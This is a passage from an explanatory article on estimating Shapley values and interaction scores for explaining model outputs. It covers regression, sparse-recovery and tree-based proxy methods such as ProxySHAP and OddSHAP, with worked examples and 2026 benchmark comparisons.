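Regression also uses every evaluation to estimate every score. KernelSHAP, a standard method for Shapley values, fits a function with one term per factor to the sampled outputs and returns its coefficients. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) adds terms for groups of factors and converts the fitted function back into Shapley values, which made the estimates more accurate in the paper's tests. KernelSHAP-IQ uses regression to estimate the interaction scores themselves.

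A regression's error comes only from what its terms cannot explain, so if the model has no dividends above the fitted order and its outputs have no noise, the estimates are exact once there are enough coalitions to determine the coefficients. But fitting single factors and pairs takes 210 coefficients for twenty factors and 5,050 for a hundred. Adding groups of three raises the count for a hundred factors to 166,750, and the work of solving the regression grows with the square of the number of coefficients.

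### Looking for the few large dividends

Sparse recovery avoids this growth by assuming that only K dividends differ from zero, without knowing which ones. Kang and colleagues hold some factors on, vary the rest, and compute dividends for this smaller table. If we keep C on in the prompt and vary A and B, the four scores are 0, 10, 40 and 60, and the smaller table has these dividends:

| Group | Dividend in the smaller table | Original dividends it combines |
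|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 for A, 0 for AC |
| B | 40 | 20 for B, 20 for BC |
| A, B | 10 | 20 for AB, −10 for ABC |

The entry for A contains only one nonzero dividend. The algorithm switches C off to find out which group that dividend belongs to. The entry stays at 10, so the dividend belongs to A alone. If the entry had dropped to zero, the dividend would have belonged to A and C together. The algorithm repeats this test with different factors held on. It subtracts each identified dividend from the other smaller tables, which leaves more entries with a single unknown dividend.

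This takes on the order of K · n evaluations, or K · t · log n if no group with a nonzero dividend has more than t factors. The proofs assume that n is large and that the nonzero dividends belong to randomly chosen groups. The basic version also needs all other dividends to be exactly zero, though a second version tolerates some noise. Both estimates leave out constants. With ten factors and 50 large dividends, K · n is already 500, about half the full table, so sparse recovery is little use at that size.

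SPEX and ProxySPEX, both from 2025, look for a few large terms in the Fourier basis instead. ProxySPEX first fits boosted trees (a series of small decision trees whose outputs are summed) to the sampled coalitions. It then extracts the trees' Fourier terms, keeps the largest ones until they account for 95% of the sum of squared coefficients, refits their coefficients, and converts them to the index. ProxySPEX has to drop some terms because a tree of depth d can have up to about 4^d of them.

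### A tree with a correction

ProxySHAP, the method of Thies and colleagues, also fits boosted trees to the sampled coalitions but skips the Fourier terms. It adds up the contributions of the leaves to get the exact index of the trees, and then estimates what the trees got wrong. Since the index is linear in v, it splits into two parts:

I(S) for v = I(S) for the trees + I(S) for the residual

The residual is the model's output minus the trees' prediction. ProxySHAP estimates the residual's index with the same weighted sum that SHAP-IQ uses for the model's output. This sum works much better for residuals because they are usually much smaller than the outputs.

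Suppose the trees reproduce every score in our prompt except the full prompt's, which they predict as 64 instead of 60. Their index for A and B is then 17, and the residual's index is −2. Sampling the residual gives a standard deviation of 5.3 per evaluation, compared with 128 for sampling the original scores.

The correction removes the trees' bias but adds sampling error. For indices up to order k, Thies and colleagues recommend it when there are fewer than 30 factors, or when the number of evaluations is much larger than n^(k−1). The second condition is only a rough guide, since n^(k−1) is only 50 for pairs among 50 factors. In their tests, medium-sized games needed more than 10,000 evaluations before the correction helped. For groups of three in games with more than 30 factors, the correction made the estimates worse even with many evaluations.

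In tests with 35,000 evaluations, the correction stopped helping for Banzhaf pair scores at about 35 factors, but still helped for Shapley pair scores at 90. Banzhaf scores did worse even though the correction's error bound for the Banzhaf index grows only with √n.

ProxySHAP uses the same coalitions to fit the trees and to correct them. Trees usually fit their training data better than new data, so the residuals on these coalitions probably understate the error on other coalitions, and the proof of the error bound does not strictly apply. Even so, splitting the coalitions into two sets, one for each step, gave worse results, presumably because each step then had less data.

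### Why pairs of opposite coalitions help

Many estimators of Shapley values measure each sampled coalition together with its complement, which has every factor switched the other way. This is known as paired sampling, and it makes the estimates more accurate because of a symmetry in the Shapley value. A factor i has the same weight when it joins T as when it joins all the factors outside T. Its two contributions add up to

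[v(T ∪ {i}) − v(N∖(T ∪ {i}))] + [v(N∖T) − v(T)]

Each bracket is the difference between the value of a coalition and the value of its complement. Shapley values depend only on these differences, which determine the odd part of v. The even part, which is the same for a coalition and its complement, cancels.

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) proves that paired sampling splits the regression into separate problems for the odd and the even part, so errors in fitting the even part cannot affect the Shapley values. This explains a result in *PolySHAP*, where KernelSHAP with paired sampling gives exactly the same Shapley values as a regression that also includes all pairs. Likewise, once the regression includes all groups of three, adding the groups of four does not change the Shapley values. The new estimator, OddSHAP, uses boosted trees to choose a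 limited number of odd-order Fourier terms and fits only those.

Pairing is not guaranteed to help, because m evaluations then give only m/2 separate observations of the odd part. It did help on all the datasets in their comparison.

The interaction index of a pair, by contrast, depends only on the even part, because swapping "on" and "off" leaves the index unchanged. In the prompt, the even part is 30 for the empty and the full prompt, 25 for A and its complement BC, 15 for B and AC, and 25 for C and AB. If these numbers replace the scores, the index of A and B is still 15, but all three Shapley values are zero. An estimator that discards the even part therefore cannot estimate pair interactions, even if its Shapley values are accurate.

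### What the 2026 benchmarks found

Thies and colleagues compared ProxySHAP with other estimators, including permutation sampling, SHAP-IQ, SVARM-IQ, KernelSHAP-IQ and ProxySPEX. They explained 30 cases in each of 54 datasets, which had 12 to 1,776 factors, and measured squared error relative to the squared size of the true scores. ProxySHAP usually had the lowest error for groups of two and three factors, often by orders of magnitude.

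According to the abstract, the method has the lowest error at both small and large budgets, but the detailed results include exceptions. On three datasets with 33 to 36 factors, KernelSHAP-IQ was more accurate for pairs when it had enough evaluations. A simple regression on dividends was also more accurate than the trees in some games.

Fourteen of the datasets have 12 to 16 factors, so a full table takes 4,096 to 65,536 evaluations. The models explained on these datasets include a film-review classifier, image classifiers, and TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data. They are a fairer test of a tree-based method than the larger tabular datasets, where the explained model itself consists of boosted trees. ProxySHAP also did well on the models that are not tree-based. No dataset has fewer than 12 factors, so the benchmark does not directly test games whose full table takes 2,048 evaluations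 or fewer.

For CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the games have about 60 to 72 factors, so there is no exact answer to compare with. Thies and colleagues instead checked how well the scores identified important parts of the input. With 1,000 to 100,000 evaluations, ProxySHAP without the correction gave the best results for the computing time. Adding the correction took about ten times as long and did not improve the results.

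The OddSHAP benchmark by Fumagalli and colleagues covers Shapley values only, in eight games with 14 to 101 factors. The table shows the mean squared errors for four of them, in units of 10⁻⁵, with about 100 evaluations per factor except in the cancer game, which had 76:

| Estimator | Film reviews, n = 14 | Images, n = 16 | House prices, n = 15 | Cancer diagnosis, n = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of outputs, as in SHAP-IQ | 75 | 12 | 2,800 | 2,200 |
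| Permutation sampling | 62 | 12 | 530 | 11 |
| LeverageSHAP (improved KernelSHAP) | 7.7 | 3.5 | 34 | 3.2 |
| Boosted trees alone | 36 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 42 |
| Boosted trees with correction | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 30 |
| Factorial design, no interactions of order 5 or higher | 160 | 53 | 0.18 | 0.064 |
| OddSHAP | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.051 | 0.42 |
| Evaluations used | 1,440 | 1,705 | 1,722 | 2,281 |

Errors are comparable only within a column, since the outputs have different scales. For the film reviews, the best methods used 9% of the full table and had a typical error of about 0.006 in the model's output. That is accurate enough to find the most important words, but not to tell apart two words whose scores differ by 0.005.

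Kim and Lee argue that exact scores are still necessary for debugging a model and for testing the estimators themselves. A surprising exact score can come from the model or from noise in its outputs, but not from the choice of coalitions.

### Can these methods miss large groups?

The factorial design in the table treats all interactions of five or more factors as zero. It works very well for house prices and cancer diagnosis, where the explained models are boosted trees. For the two neural networks, it is less accurate than permutation sampling, which makes no assumptions about interactions. Fumagalli and colleagues found that interactions of five or more factors are largely negligible in the trees but not in the networks.

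A method with a theoretically sound correction for this bias reduced the error from 53 to 6.8 on the images but increased it slightly, from 160 to 180, on the film reviews.

Boosted trees have a similar limitation. A leaf contributes only to groups whose members all appear on the path to it, so trees of depth 3 have no dividends for groups of four or more, however many trees there are. Thies and colleagues found that 2,000 trees of this depth worked best for games with more than 1,000 factors. Deeper trees became more useful as the number of evaluations grew.

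How we choose the coalitions also affects whether we can detect a large group's dividend. Suppose there are twenty factors, and a group of ten has a large dividend. If all coalition sizes are equally likely, a random coalition contains the whole group with probability 1/11, so the dividend counts in about 91 of 1,000 evaluations on average. If we instead flip a coin to decide whether to include each factor, it counts in only about one.

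Refitting the coefficients in ProxySPEX improves the terms it has selected but cannot recover a group it missed. ProxySHAP can in principle recover every group its trees missed, because its correction uses the residual, which includes those groups. OddSHAP doesn't need to find every group, because its regression gives the right Shapley values even with terms missing, provided it covers all coalitions.

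ProxySHAP and OddSHAP are proven to be "consistent", meaning that they give the exact answer once the sample includes all 2ⁿ coalitions, but at that point we could compute the scores directly. In practice, the error after a few thousand evaluations matters more, and it depends on the model.

We can check the scores that matter most with the simplest estimator. For a pair among twenty factors, 100 new random backgrounds take at most 400 evaluations and give an independent estimate with a standard error of D/10. This estimate doesn't require sparse dividends or a model that trees can represent. If it differs from the proxy's score by several standard errors, the proxy's score is probably wrong. Testing the proxy's predictions on new coalitions is also useful but less direct, because small errors in four outputs can add up to a large error in a joint effect.
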